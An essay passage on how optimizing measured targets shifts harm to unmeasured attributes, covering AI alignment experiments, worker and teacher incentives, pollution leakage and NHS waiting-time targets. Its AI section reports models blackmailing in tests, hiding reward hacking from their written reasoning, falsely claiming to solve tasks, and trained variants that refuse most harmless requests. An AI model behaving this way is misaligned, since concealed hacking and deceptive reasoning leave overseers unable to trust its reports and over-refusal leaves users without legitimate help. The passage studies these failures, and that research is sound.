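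The advice examples differed in quality as well as subject, so the result does not by itself show that broad training beats narrow training. Claude Sonnet 4 had rewritten each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Training on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on the separate audit measures. Misbehaviour elsewhere was not shown to have grown, so this was not displacement. The harm was that the principal, here the developers, lost a warning sign. A high blackmail rate had indicated a wider problem, which remained after training lowered the rate.

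Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, found a similar lack of spread. They had AI agents invent training methods to correct ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents worked on one failure at a time and usually had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, but the researchers also tested using only one.

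One such test concerned *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on the benchmark it was designed for. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

The researchers then gave each of three teams of agents one benchmark for *jailbreaks*, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. All three teams improved their scores on their own benchmark. On refusal benchmarks a team had not seen, its winning method made almost no difference on average, as one score rose and two fell.

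The attribute most clearly at risk was willingness to answer harmless requests. A model can score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing nearly everything, so the researchers rejected methods that increased unnecessary refusals. The rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark and 95.2% on another, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted ones. Under the most extreme method, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Here the pressure did move to an attribute that the benchmark left out, and stopping it required a separate protection.

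### Correcting ten failures together

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues protected three general abilities: knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. They disqualified a method if it caused a statistically clear drop in any of them. Scores for following instructions still fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Each of these drops was within its margin of error. The test used only 200 prompts, so a method would usually pass unless the score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. But if training had no real effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they shared the same prompts and some shared a starting model. Even so, the pattern suggests a real loss that each test was too small to detect. A protection that allows any drop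 within the margin of error may therefore let the protected score fall further than intended.

These ten runs do not show whether correcting one failure worsened the other nine, because each run measured only the failure it was meant to correct. Two longer runs come closer to showing this. For a week, agents trained models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters and scored each attempt on ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, using a slightly different list that included misinformation and encouraging emotional reliance. An automated auditor tried to provoke these behaviours in 548 conversations with each trained model.

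All ten behaviours improved in 116 of 340 attempts on the smaller model and in 141 of 227 on the larger one. Helping users with harmful projects got worse most often, in 135 attempts on the smaller model and 51 on the larger. Most of these changes were small. A check for statistically significant deterioration in any of the ten behaviours triggered only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger.

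So the ten behaviours were largely compatible. But the score rewarded methods that improved all ten, and the agents had a week to look for them. Someone who corrects one behaviour without measuring the other nine has no such score to guide them. The result is therefore stronger evidence that optimizing for many measured behaviours can work than that optimizing for a few leaves the rest unharmed.

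A trade-off did appear, again with helpfulness. The highest-scoring attempt on the smaller model scored 48.0, against 21.6 for the best accepted attempt, and did better on nine of the ten behaviours. The researchers rejected it because it refused too many reasonable requests, which was at least part of the reason for 69 of the 73 rejections for this model.

On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the rejected model's average rating for unnecessary refusal was 1.87, and the accepted model's was 1.05. Even an average of 1.87 could include some serious refusals. The rule protected helpfulness but sacrificed more than half of the available safety score. We can't tell from the experiment whether the rejected model was really worse, because that depends on how much a principal values answers to harmless requests.

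Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the research that the accepted methods may have damaged important abilities that nobody measured. It also gives political bias as an example of a failure the study didn't cover. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) on other tasks.

### Training on a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice cheating. A principal may therefore want a model to mention any shortcut it takes. Training that rewards or penalizes the written reasoning itself may damage this attribute.

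Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

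The 61% refers to words, and the number of hacks the model openly discussed probably fell by much less. If hacks rose by the same 26% as signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would then have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, so most of the change would have come from additional hacks that it didn't mention.

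Google analysed an existing run instead of planning an experiment, so the result is better evidence for some effects than for others. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning made the model less open, but much weaker evidence that it increased hacking, because a model can get better at hacking without such training.

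The hacking continued in a less visible form, as in Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy. The fall in openness is displacement because openness had been fairly high before the training.

A restriction that isn't aimed at hacking may also make hacking harder to see. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Some of the training included a KL penalty on departures from the model's earlier behaviour. Models trained with the penalty still learned to hack, but they claimed in their reasoning that they were really solving the problem. This may be because frank discussion of cheating is unusual text, so the penalty discourages it. The penalty also had an advantage, because the researchers saw more misbehaviour outside the original tasks without it.

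### Factory workers who are paid for quantity

Experiments with paid workers more directly test the multitask model, which predicts that rewarding quantity can reduce quality. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered Chinese factory workers extra pay for producing more and hired inspectors to secretly check the quality of the products.

Workers gave up some quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose basic pay was a flat rate, not among those who already earned a piece rate (a fixed amount for each item). Hong and colleagues explain this with a model in which a new bonus changes behaviour less when workers already have a reason to produce more. The piece rate may have done some of the possible damage to quality before the experiment began, just as an agent that has already drained well-being cannot drain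 it again.

This design is unusually good at detecting displacement because inspectors measured the neglected attribute secretly. If the workers had known about the inspections, they might have maintained quality because of them. The difference between the two groups is less certain, since a significant effect in only one group does not prove that the effects differ.

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, reached a contrary result. In their laboratory and field experiments, piece rates could raise both quantity and quality compared with a fixed wage. They explain this by what workers infer from the contract. An employer who can't check quality would be unwise to pay by the piece, so a worker offered a piece rate may conclude that the employer can check it, and work carefully to avoid being caught doing poor work.

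Both results could be right. The factory workers already had jobs and probably had a fair idea of how closely anyone checked their output, so they would have learned little from a bonus. New workers can infer more from the terms of pay. If this is the explanation, their extra care should fade once they discover that nobody is checking, and a short experiment would overstate the long-run quality of their work.

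### Teachers who are paid for test scores

In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) randomly chose 50 of 100 primary schools in rural Kenya and, for two years, offered teachers there prizes based on pupils' exam results. The prizes were worth 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary. To discourage schools from letting weak pupils drop out, the prize formula gave a low score to any pupil who missed the exams.

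Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams, and the gains did not last after the prizes ended. Teachers held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams, but they were absent as often as before, set no more homework and taught in the same way. The rule about missing pupils increased attendance at the exams but did not change the dropout rate.

This is evidence that teachers raised scores without producing much more lasting learning. Scores on the other exams did not improve, but that doesn't show that the prizes reduced other learning.

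In India, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) found a broader improvement. Their *Teacher Performance Pay* describes an experiment in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. Bonuses depended on each teacher's own results in 100 schools and on the whole school's results in another 100, while a third group of 100 schools had no bonuses. The bonuses rewarded improvement in mathematics and language and averaged about 3% of annual pay.

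After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. A gain of 0.27 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The pupils also did better in science and social studies, which did not count toward their teachers' bonuses.

Muralidharan (2012) followed the programme for longer in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses gained 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language. They gained almost as much in the unrewarded subjects, 0.52 in science and 0.30 in social studies.

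The results in Kenya and India differed because of what teachers did when they were present. In Kenya the extra effort went mainly into exam preparation, while Indian teachers also reported setting more homework and teaching extra classes. Spare time alone cannot explain the difference. Teachers with time to spare can do more of the rewarded work without doing less of the rest, but absence was common in both countries, and the incentives did not reduce it in either.

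The Indian tests may have encouraged this, because they included questions designed to check understanding. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both these and the questions they could answer by rote. If coaching alone cannot raise a score very far, a teacher who wants the bonus has to teach the subject. The payment rules also differed. A Kenyan school had to beat other schools to win a prize, whereas an Indian bonus grew with the improvement in scores, so even a teacher with no hope of being among the best had a reason to try.

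The two experiments also measured different kinds of unrewarded learning. The Kenyan experiment used other exams to test whether gains carried over from one exam to another. Gains from practising a particular exam would not carry over. The Indian experiment measured learning in other subjects. A child who reads better can learn more from a science book and understand more of the questions in a science test, so mathematics and language may be complements in production for the other subjects.

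These explanations are hard to separate because the two programmes differed in so many ways. To isolate the effect of the test, an experiment could offer the same bonus in every school but base it on a predictable exam in some and a test of understanding in others. It could also measure results in subjects with little connection to reading or arithmetic, such as music or sport, where displacement would be easier to find.

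## Pollution that moves to unregulated substances, places and times

A factory in one county may have to cut its smoke while a similar factory in the next county does not. Economists treat such differences as *natural experiments*, in which circumstances determine which places are protected. The usual method, *difference-in-differences*, takes the change in emissions at regulated factories after a rule begins and subtracts the change at unregulated ones over the same years. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession, cancels out.

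The method fails if the two groups were already on different paths, so researchers compare their trends in the years before the rule. It also overstates the reduction if pollution moves to the comparison group. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes. A rule makes one cut its emissions to 80, and half of the cut moves to the other, which now emits 110. The estimated reduction is 30 tonnes, but the regulated factory cut only 20 and the total fell by only 10. *Leakage* is the part of a regulated harm that reappears in an unregulated substance, place or time, and here the leakage rate is 50%. To measure it, researchers need another comparison group that the displaced pollution does not reach.

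### From air to water

Much of the evidence comes from the US Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air. If a monitor records a concentration above the limit, the EPA can declare the county in "nonattainment", and the state must then plan reductions, often through stricter limits on factories.

Gibson (2016), in *Regulation-induced pollution substitution*, followed the emissions that large US plants reported from 1992 to 2014. Only plants within about a kilometre of a monitor that had recorded an air-quality violation clearly reduced their air emissions, so he counted only those as regulated. Their emissions of particles to the air fell by 38%, while their discharges to water rose by 105%. Scrubbers can cause this shift because they clean exhaust gases by spraying liquid through them, and the plant must then dispose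 of the dirty liquid. One power plant installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality and dumped the waste in a nearby river.

The shift is smaller by weight than in percentage terms, because average air emissions were about six times average water emissions. At a plant with that ratio, the extra water pollution would weigh a little under half as much as the reduction in air pollution. This estimate is rough, because most plants reported no discharges to water and the statistical range for the increase in water pollution runs from 6% to nearly 300%.

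In *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution* (2003), Michael Greenstone had found no such shift in the iron and steel industry. Gibson offers two reasons. Greenstone counted every plant in a nonattainment county as regulated, which mixes a few plants under pressure with many that regulators left alone. He also looked at year-to-year changes, although plants tend to cut emissions once and then stay at the new level. When Gibson applied the county-wide definition to his own data, the effects on water and land almost disappeared.

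His own definition also has a weakness, because he chose the one-kilometre limit by looking at where air emissions fell, and at some other distances the increase in water pollution is no longer statistically significant. However, plants that emitted nothing to the air but were near the same monitors showed almost no change in their water pollution, as we would expect if air rules caused the shift.

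The results also vary by industry. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Industry | Air | Water | Land on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary metals | −4%* | +219% | −78% |
| Wood products | −65% | −16%* | +214% |
| Utilities | −58%* | +97%* | +474% |

Each row is based on few regulated plants. The first row is hard to explain as a simple shift from air to water pollution, because air emissions barely changed.

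*From air to water* (Xiang, Fan and Yu, 2026) found a shift in the same direction in China, under a policy that singled out certain cities for air pollution control. Regulated firms cut sulphur dioxide by 15.9%, but their *chemical oxygen demand*, a standard measure of water pollution based on how much oxygen it takes to break down the waste, rose by 11.0%. The two figures do not give a leakage rate, because a tonne of one is not comparable to a tonne of the other.

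### Removing the cheapest compounds

Ozone, a main component of smog, forms when volatile organic compounds react with nitrogen oxides in sunlight. Some of these organic compounds produce much more ozone than others. US federal petrol standards let refiners choose how to comply, while California specified which compounds they had to remove.

Auffhammer and Kellogg (2011), in *Clearing the Air*, compared places and periods with different petrol rules. The federal standards did not improve air quality, because the cheapest way to comply left in the petrol the compounds that form the most ozone. California's rule significantly reduced ozone. Aldy and Auffhammer (2023), in *Localizing Environmental Regulation*, still found large improvements from California's petrol, but small or statistically insignificant ones from petrol made under the other rules.

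Neither study shows that the harmful compounds increased, so the federal result is not displacement. Refiners had no reason to remove those compounds. A limit on a total works poorly when some of the substances it counts are much more harmful than the same amount of others.

### Replacing one chemical with another

When people became worried about bisphenol A, which can mimic the hormone oestrogen, many manufacturers of till receipts and plastics switched to bisphenol S. Bisphenol S has a similar structure and also shows hormonal activity in laboratory tests. This resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, because the replacement may do the same kind of harm. How much of the harm returned would be hard to calculate, since that depends on how much of each chemical people are exposed to and what it does at those doses.

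The petrol additive MTBE shifted pollution from air to groundwater. After 1990, US areas with too much ozone had to use petrol containing extra oxygen, which burns more completely. The rules did not name an additive, and by the late 1990s refiners were using MTBE in 87% of this petrol, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI, 2016). MTBE dissolves easily in water, and it leaked from underground tanks into groundwater. Small amounts can make drinking water taste and smell unpleasant. Several states later banned MTBE.

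### When unregulated pollutants fall too

Whether an unregulated pollutant rises or falls depends largely on how a plant complies. A filter catches a pollutant after it forms, and someone still has to dispose of it. Burning less fuel prevents the pollutant and everything else that fuel would have released. Filters therefore tend to make pollutants substitutes, in the sense used earlier, while saving fuel makes them complements.

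Xiang and colleagues found evidence for this distinction. The shift from air to water was weaker where firms reduced pollution within the production process.

Regulating one pollutant can also reduce others. Climate Policy Initiative's *Clearing the Air* (2012) predicted that California's carbon market would improve the air around oil refineries, because more efficient refineries burn less fuel. It reported that refineries in the European Union, which already had a carbon market, had made above-average cuts in air pollution, but it predicted smaller gains in California, where refineries had less scope to switch fuels. The European comparison is weaker evidence than a natural experiment because it doesn't show what refineries would have done without the carbon market.

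A larger example is China's Top 1,000 programme, which limited energy use at the country's biggest industrial consumers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Conglomerates*, compared these firms with firms in similar industries that were regulated only later. Regulated firms cut their energy use by about 16% by producing about 20% less, with no clear change in efficiency. Most of the energy came from coal, so cutting energy use also reduces local air pollution, which the programme did not target.

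The researchers calculate that the programme was worthwhile if avoiding a ton of carbon is worth at least $161 in total, of which better health from cleaner air could account for $4 to $17. They estimate that the equivalent health benefit in the United States would be $78.

In 1987 governments agreed to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they destroy the ozone layer. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so phasing them out slowed global warming as well. Manufacturers partly replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not destroy ozone but do trap heat, and this offset some of the climate benefit. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons too.

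Some unregulated discharges in Gibson's data fell. Metals plants put 78% less waste on land at their own sites, as the table shows, and utilities sent 85% less to outside water treatment works. These decreases are as uncertain as the increases because each industry has so few regulated plants.

### Other plants and other regions

A firm that has to pollute less at one plant can produce more at another. Among plants in unregulated counties, Gibson compared those whose parent firm had a regulated plant in the same broad industry with those whose parent firm did not. Air emissions at an unregulated plant rose by about 13% for each regulated plant in the firm.

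For an average firm, he calculates the leakage rate as follows.

1. The firm has 1.4 regulated plants. Each emitted 8,970 pounds and cuts 38%, for a total reduction of about 4,770 pounds.
2. It also has 21 unregulated plants that emitted an average of 717 pounds each. They increase their emissions by 13% for each of the 1.4 regulated plants, for a total rise of about 2,740 pounds.
3. The rise offsets 57% of the reduction.

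Gibson's published version, *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (2019), puts the increase at 11% instead of 13%, which would lower the leakage rate to about 49% if nothing else in the calculation changed. The rate is very uncertain either way, because the statistical range for the 13% figure alone is consistent with anything from about 13% leakage to complete leakage.

A leak of 57% may undo less than 57% of the benefit, because the additional pollution goes to counties where the air is cleaner and the average population is about a third as large. If the harm per pound of pollution were proportional to a county's population, the leak would cancel only about a fifth of the benefit.

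In *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2026) followed the effects of the law's 1970 amendments over about twenty years. They found that employment in polluting industries fell by 25% in regulated counties relative to unregulated ones. They then built a model of trade between regions and estimated that about 60% of this gap (roughly 15 percentage points) came from losses in regulated counties and about 40% (roughly 10 points) from leakage, meaning gains elsewhere.

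The 40% figure is not comparable to Gibson's 57% because it describes jobs and is a share of the gap between two groups of counties. The researchers found no measurable increase in pollution in unregulated counties, possibly because cleaner air arriving from regulated areas offset the pollution from additional production. They estimate that the amendments saved about 10,500 lives a year overall, despite the shift in production.

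In the Top 1,000 programme, unregulated firms in the same conglomerates as regulated ones raised their output by about 12% relative to similar firms outside those conglomerates. *Regulating Conglomerates* calculates that this replaced 40% of the output that regulated firms had lost. Only affiliates in the same narrow industry as the regulated firms increased their output, which is good evidence that conglomerates were moving production. Other firms in heavily regulated industries also expanded. After accounting for both kinds of leakage, the paper estimates that the programme cut total industrial energy use by 4%.

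They contrast this with earlier research on French firms in the EU carbon market, which found that reductions in energy use did not spill over to unregulated firms. The French firms had not significantly reduced their production. If a firm cuts emissions without producing less, its affiliates and competitors have no lost output to replace.

### Upstream and downstream of a monitor

A monitoring station on a river detects only pollution that enters the water upstream of it. From 2003, China's central government tied the promotion of local officials to readings from such stations. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compares polluting firms just upstream of a station with those just downstream. Chemical oxygen demand from the upstream firms was more than 57% lower, and these firms were more than 24% less productive, mainly because they had to spend money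 on pollution control.

Differences between the sites do not easily explain the productivity gap, because it appeared only after the promotion rule, only in polluting industries, and mostly in cities whose leaders could still hope for promotion.

However, a gap between neighbours does not show that pollution moved. Suppose two factories each emitted 100 tonnes before the rule. If the upstream factory then cut its emissions to 43 tonnes and the downstream one changed nothing, the gap would be 57%. If production instead moved downstream and total emissions stayed the same, emissions of about 60 and 140 tonnes would give the same gap, so the comparison does not yield a leakage rate. Industrial emissions of this kind fell nationally after 2003, which makes complete displacement unlikely.

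Chen, Kahn and colleagues found in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that polluting industry moved upstream along the Yangtze, where rules were stricter in some regions than in others. Waste released upstream can harm everyone farther down the river, so a shift like this can do more harm than the original pollution did. The rules also focused on chemical oxygen demand, so officials had little reason to act on more harmful pollutants.

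Pollution can be sent to other places without a protection causing it. Many US coal plants stand near county or state borders, where little of their own county or state is downwind. *Downwind and Out* reports that the Clean Air Act had little effect on this pattern, so it mostly reflects neglect of the neighbours rather than displacement caused by the Act.

### Days without a monitor

To save money, the EPA let many monitors for particle pollution run only one day in six, on dates published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution near these monitors on the days they were off. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's recent pollution had been above the annual limit, and was almost zero when its air had been good.

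Zou found little evidence that this pollution had moved from monitored to unmonitored days. When the EPA permanently retired a monitor, pollution rose on the days when it would have run and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on monitored days without making up for it later, so the leakage rate was probably close to zero. But the monitor overstated the reduction, because a 1.6% cut on one day in six lowers average pollution by less than 0.3%, while the monitor records the full 1.6%.

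Local governments may have contributed to this shift. On days when monitors were running, they were about 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy.

More recent evidence points to larger gaps. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covers 2014 to 2020. Pollution near monitors that ran one day in three was about 9% higher on the days they were off. For monitors that normally ran every day, the difference was about 4%. The result for monitors that ran one day in six was inconclusive.

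Zou had found almost no gap for monitors that ran one day in three, so the inspectors' results do not simply confirm his. The inspectors studied later years and used different data, which combined satellite measurements with ground monitor readings. Those monitors run only on certain days, so the method itself might create some difference between days. The EPA's air office said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the inspectors.

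The inspectors identified 173 monitors where the nearby air was dirtier when the monitor was off. At 31 of these, the recorded pollution met the national standard but would fail it if the difference were added. The inspectors did not find deliberate cheating at any site, though they describe an allegation that a company in Texas used live state data to adjust its emissions around a nearby monitor.

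The EPA stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024. This is similar to the strategic secrecy that Ederer, Holden and Meyer analysed, but weaker than choosing dates at random. If monitors keep running at regular intervals, anyone who knows one date can work out the rest. Running every monitor daily would solve this particular problem but would cost more.

### Caps on total emissions

A cap limits the combined emissions of all the plants it covers. The regulator issues permits that add up to the cap, and a plant that wants to emit more has to get permits from one that will emit less. Production can still move between covered plants, but this cannot raise their total emissions.

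Pollution can still gather in particular neighbourhoods. This was a common criticism of RECLAIM, an emissions trading programme in Southern California. Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022) summarizes evidence that RECLAIM cut emissions by 20% compared with firms outside it. Pollution fell for every group studied, though by more for Black residents than for white residents and by less for Hispanic residents. Evidence of local concentrations in trading programmes generally was limited.

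A cap on total emissions prevents leakage from raising the total, but it can also prevent a local cut from lowering it. Suppose three regions emit 40, 30 and 30 tonnes under a cap of 100, with every permit in use. The first region closes a power plant that emits 10 tonnes. The plant no longer needs its permits, so their price falls and firms in the other regions buy them. Those regions now emit 70 tonnes instead of 60, so the total is still 100 and the leakage rate is 100%.

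With a fixed tax on each tonne instead of a cap, the closure would not make pollution cheaper for anyone else. The total would fall to 90, plus whatever other plants emitted to replace the lost electricity. Under the cap, the first region could make a lasting cut by buying 10 tonnes of permits and cancelling them, or the regulator could lower the cap to 90. The closure would also reduce the total if the cap were loose enough to leave many permits unused.

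A local cut can be worthwhile even when the total stays the same, if the pollution does less harm where it ends up. Moving 10 tonnes of soot from a crowded city to a thinly populated area probably helps, but moving the same amount of carbon dioxide makes no difference to the climate.

A fixed total also matters when a government relaxes a rule. Legal Planet's *The Sting in the Tail of the Clean Air Act* (2026) discusses exemptions from pollution limits for US coal plants. States still have to meet the national standards for air quality, so they may have to tighten limits on other sources or demand cuts from states upwind. The standards are only roughly like a cap on emissions, because they limit concentrations in the air.

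A cap also protects only the area inside its boundary. Curtis and colleagues explain that under the Clean Air Act, a plant in a nonattainment area could expand only if it secured matching reductions from other local polluters. This kept local growth from adding to local pollution, but gave firms a reason to expand elsewhere.

Widening what a regulation covers can reduce such leaks. In the *Regulating Conglomerates* model, limiting the energy use of whole conglomerates instead of individual firms saves 10% more energy for the same loss of welfare. Conglomerates then have no reason to shift production to an affiliate just to escape the limit. The government could identify affiliates from public ownership records.

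## Public-service targets and the duties they did not measure

Hospitals and schools have many more duties than a factory has pollutants, and governments can measure only some of those duties. In 1998 the British government began attaching performance targets to its departments' budgets. In England it backed the health targets with public ratings and threats to managers' jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not do this, so researchers can compare them with England.

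### What the star ratings counted

From 2001 the Department of Health gave each organization in England's National Health Service (NHS) a yearly rating of up to three stars. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, explain that each rating combined a few key targets, such as limits on waiting times, with a wider scorecard, for a total of about 50 kinds of target. By the mid-2000s the system covered about 600 *trusts*, the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. According to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*, the longest permitted wait for planned hospital care fell from 18 months in 2000 to 18 weeks in 2008.

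Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an accident and emergency (A&E) department, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. In March 2003, almost nobody on the waiting list for planned admission in England had been waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Bevan and Hood call the assumption behind such a system *synecdoche*, taking a part to stand for the whole. The government could measure waiting times fairly well, but for some other priorities it had only rough indicators, such as crude death rates, which can prompt an inquiry but not settle it. It had no usable data on much of the quality of treatment. A minister who sees a hospital meet every target therefore can't tell whether it is performing well overall, neglecting what isn't measured, meeting the targets in ways that defeat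 their purpose, or altering its records.

One comparison they cite found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care. The ratings were evidently a poor guide to that care, but this doesn't show that the targets made it worse.

### False records and displaced care

Some of the responses that Bevan and Hood document took care away from patients whom a target left out, while others changed only the records, and the two are easy to confuse.

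| Target | Response | Who lost by it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | A third of ambulance trusts appear to have altered some slower times to under 8 minutes | Nobody new, since only the record changed |
| The same | Some trusts allegedly moved depots from rural to urban areas | Rural patients |
| A&E stays of under 4 hours | Some hospitals cancelled operations during the period of measurement | Surgical patients |
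| The same | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time | Those patients, and callers who needed the ambulances |
| A bed within 12 hours of emergency admission | Staff moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds | Nobody new |
| Maximum waits for appointments and operations | Nine trusts wrongly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records | Unclear, since some cases were clerical mistakes |

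A false record hides a failure to improve, but it need not take anything from other patients.

Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the scale of either problem is uncertain. When auditors checked waiting lists at 41 trusts in 2002, they found errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of A&E patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Bevan and Hood conclude that a significant minority of trusts gamed the targets (between 7% and 33% in the studies they quote) and that the real size of the improvement is unknown.

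Advance notice of the measurement made matters worse. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Health Care Targets*, the opposition's health spokesman, Liam Fox, cited British Medical Association findings that two thirds of A&E departments had made special arrangements for a monitoring period they knew about beforehand, and that 14% of respondents to the association's staff questionnaire knew of routine surgery that hospitals had cancelled to free beds that week. US polluters also behaved better on monitored days, but the hospitals took some of their extra capacity from other patients.

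### The Bristol Eye Hospital

The gravest reported harm came from an eye hospital in Bristol. The government limited how long new outpatients could wait for a first appointment, but set no limit for patients who needed to come back. An eye surgeon told a committee of MPs that the hospital was delaying these follow-up appointments in order to meet the target, and that some patients' sight had suffered. The committee reported this in July 2003 in the Public Administration Select Committee's *On target?*

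Bevan and Hood, drawing on that report, write that the hospital's incident forms recorded 25 patients who lost vision as a result over two years, and that the true number was probably higher. Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003) describes the 25 more precisely, as people who went blind or lost some of their sight.

According to Hansard (2004), the committee's chair, Tony Wright, told MPs that press reports had raised the number from tens to hundreds, and that The Sun had made it thousands. Wright apologized to the hospital's medical director, whom broadcasters had pressed to say how many people he had blinded that week. But he agreed that people should report such consequences.

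This is good evidence of displacement, because a clinician described how it happened and the hospital had records of individual patients. It doesn't show that the target did more harm than good. Some new patients also have diseases that threaten their sight, and nobody counted the people whose sight was saved by an earlier first appointment. The health secretary, John Reid, argued similarly about suspected cancer in the *Health Care Targets* debate, saying that a consultant cannot decide which patients are urgent without seeing them first.

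A target for new patients can also increase the need for the follow-up appointments it displaces. Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments a week, 40 for new patients and 60 for follow-ups, and moves 15 from follow-ups to new patients. If a third of the 15 extra patients each week have a chronic disease and need two follow-ups a year, then after a year these patients will need 10 follow-ups a week. The clinic will then have 45 follow-up appointments a week but need 70, up from 60.

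Patients continued to suffer preventable loss of vision after the star ratings ended. A surveillance study described by the Royal College of Ophthalmologists (2017) collected reports of such cases for a year from March 2015 and identified 169 patients, 132 of whom had permanently worse sight. The College linked the problem to a lack of capacity for follow-up appointments. A hospital could have this shortage without any target, but a target for new patients affects which patients have to wait.

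### Studies that looked for displaced harm

Economists who looked for such damage across many hospitals found little. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared the change in waiting times in England with the change in Scotland. The policy cut the share of patients who waited more than six months by about 6 or 7 percentage points, according to the Office of Health Economics (2016).

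Propper and Sutton report in *Do Waiting time targets work?* that shorter waits fell too, which suggests that hospitals did not reduce long waits by making other patients wait longer. According to the Office of Health Economics, follow-up research found no loss of quality, as measured by death rates and readmissions. One possible reason is that people largely agreed that performance had to improve. Propper, Sutton and colleagues investigate whether targets work under that condition in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*. In the terms used earlier, the alignment gap may have been small.

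Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined the four-hour limit in A&E with data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. They found that waiting times fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and found no evidence of the side effects critics had predicted. This need not contradict Bevan and Hood, since a practice that harms patients at a few hospitals may barely change a national average.

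*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) is the most detailed and most favourable study of the four-hour limit. It analysed 24.7 million A&E visits between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the target was for 95% of patients to leave within four hours. A hospital that missed it in a given week was fined about $300 for each late patient, while the average payment for treating a patient was about $140.

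The whole country had the same limit, and no good records existed from before it, so Gruber and colleagues had no ordinary comparison group. They estimated one from the shape of the data.

1. They plotted how many patients left after each length of stay. The number jumped just before four hours.
2. They assumed that the limit affected only stays of between about three hours and six hours 40 minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to the rest and used it to estimate what this stretch would have looked like without the limit.
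3. They did the same for admissions, costs and deaths. Patients who would otherwise have stayed longer tend to be sicker, so the researchers adjusted for how many of them the limit had moved into the period before four hours.
4. To check the adjustment, they applied it to things that a time limit cannot change. It passed for age and for arrival by ambulance, and showed a discrepancy of only half a percentage point for sex.

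The limit shortened stays by an average of 19 minutes for the patients it affected and raised their chance of admission to a ward by 4.6 percentage points. The extra admissions involved little additional treatment, so hospitals probably made many of them to meet the limit, and they helped to raise total costs by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, and deaths within a year fell by 3.1%. If the benefit lasts only a year and causes no later costs, each year of life saved cost about $43,000.

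Shorter waits probably explain the fall in deaths better than extra admissions do. Patients with the most severe diagnoses had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest fall in mortality, but no larger rise in admissions. The limit's effect on admissions changed when wards were crowded, but its effect on deaths stayed much the same. Speed and survival therefore improved together here, and the limit on waiting also protected survival, which it did not cover.

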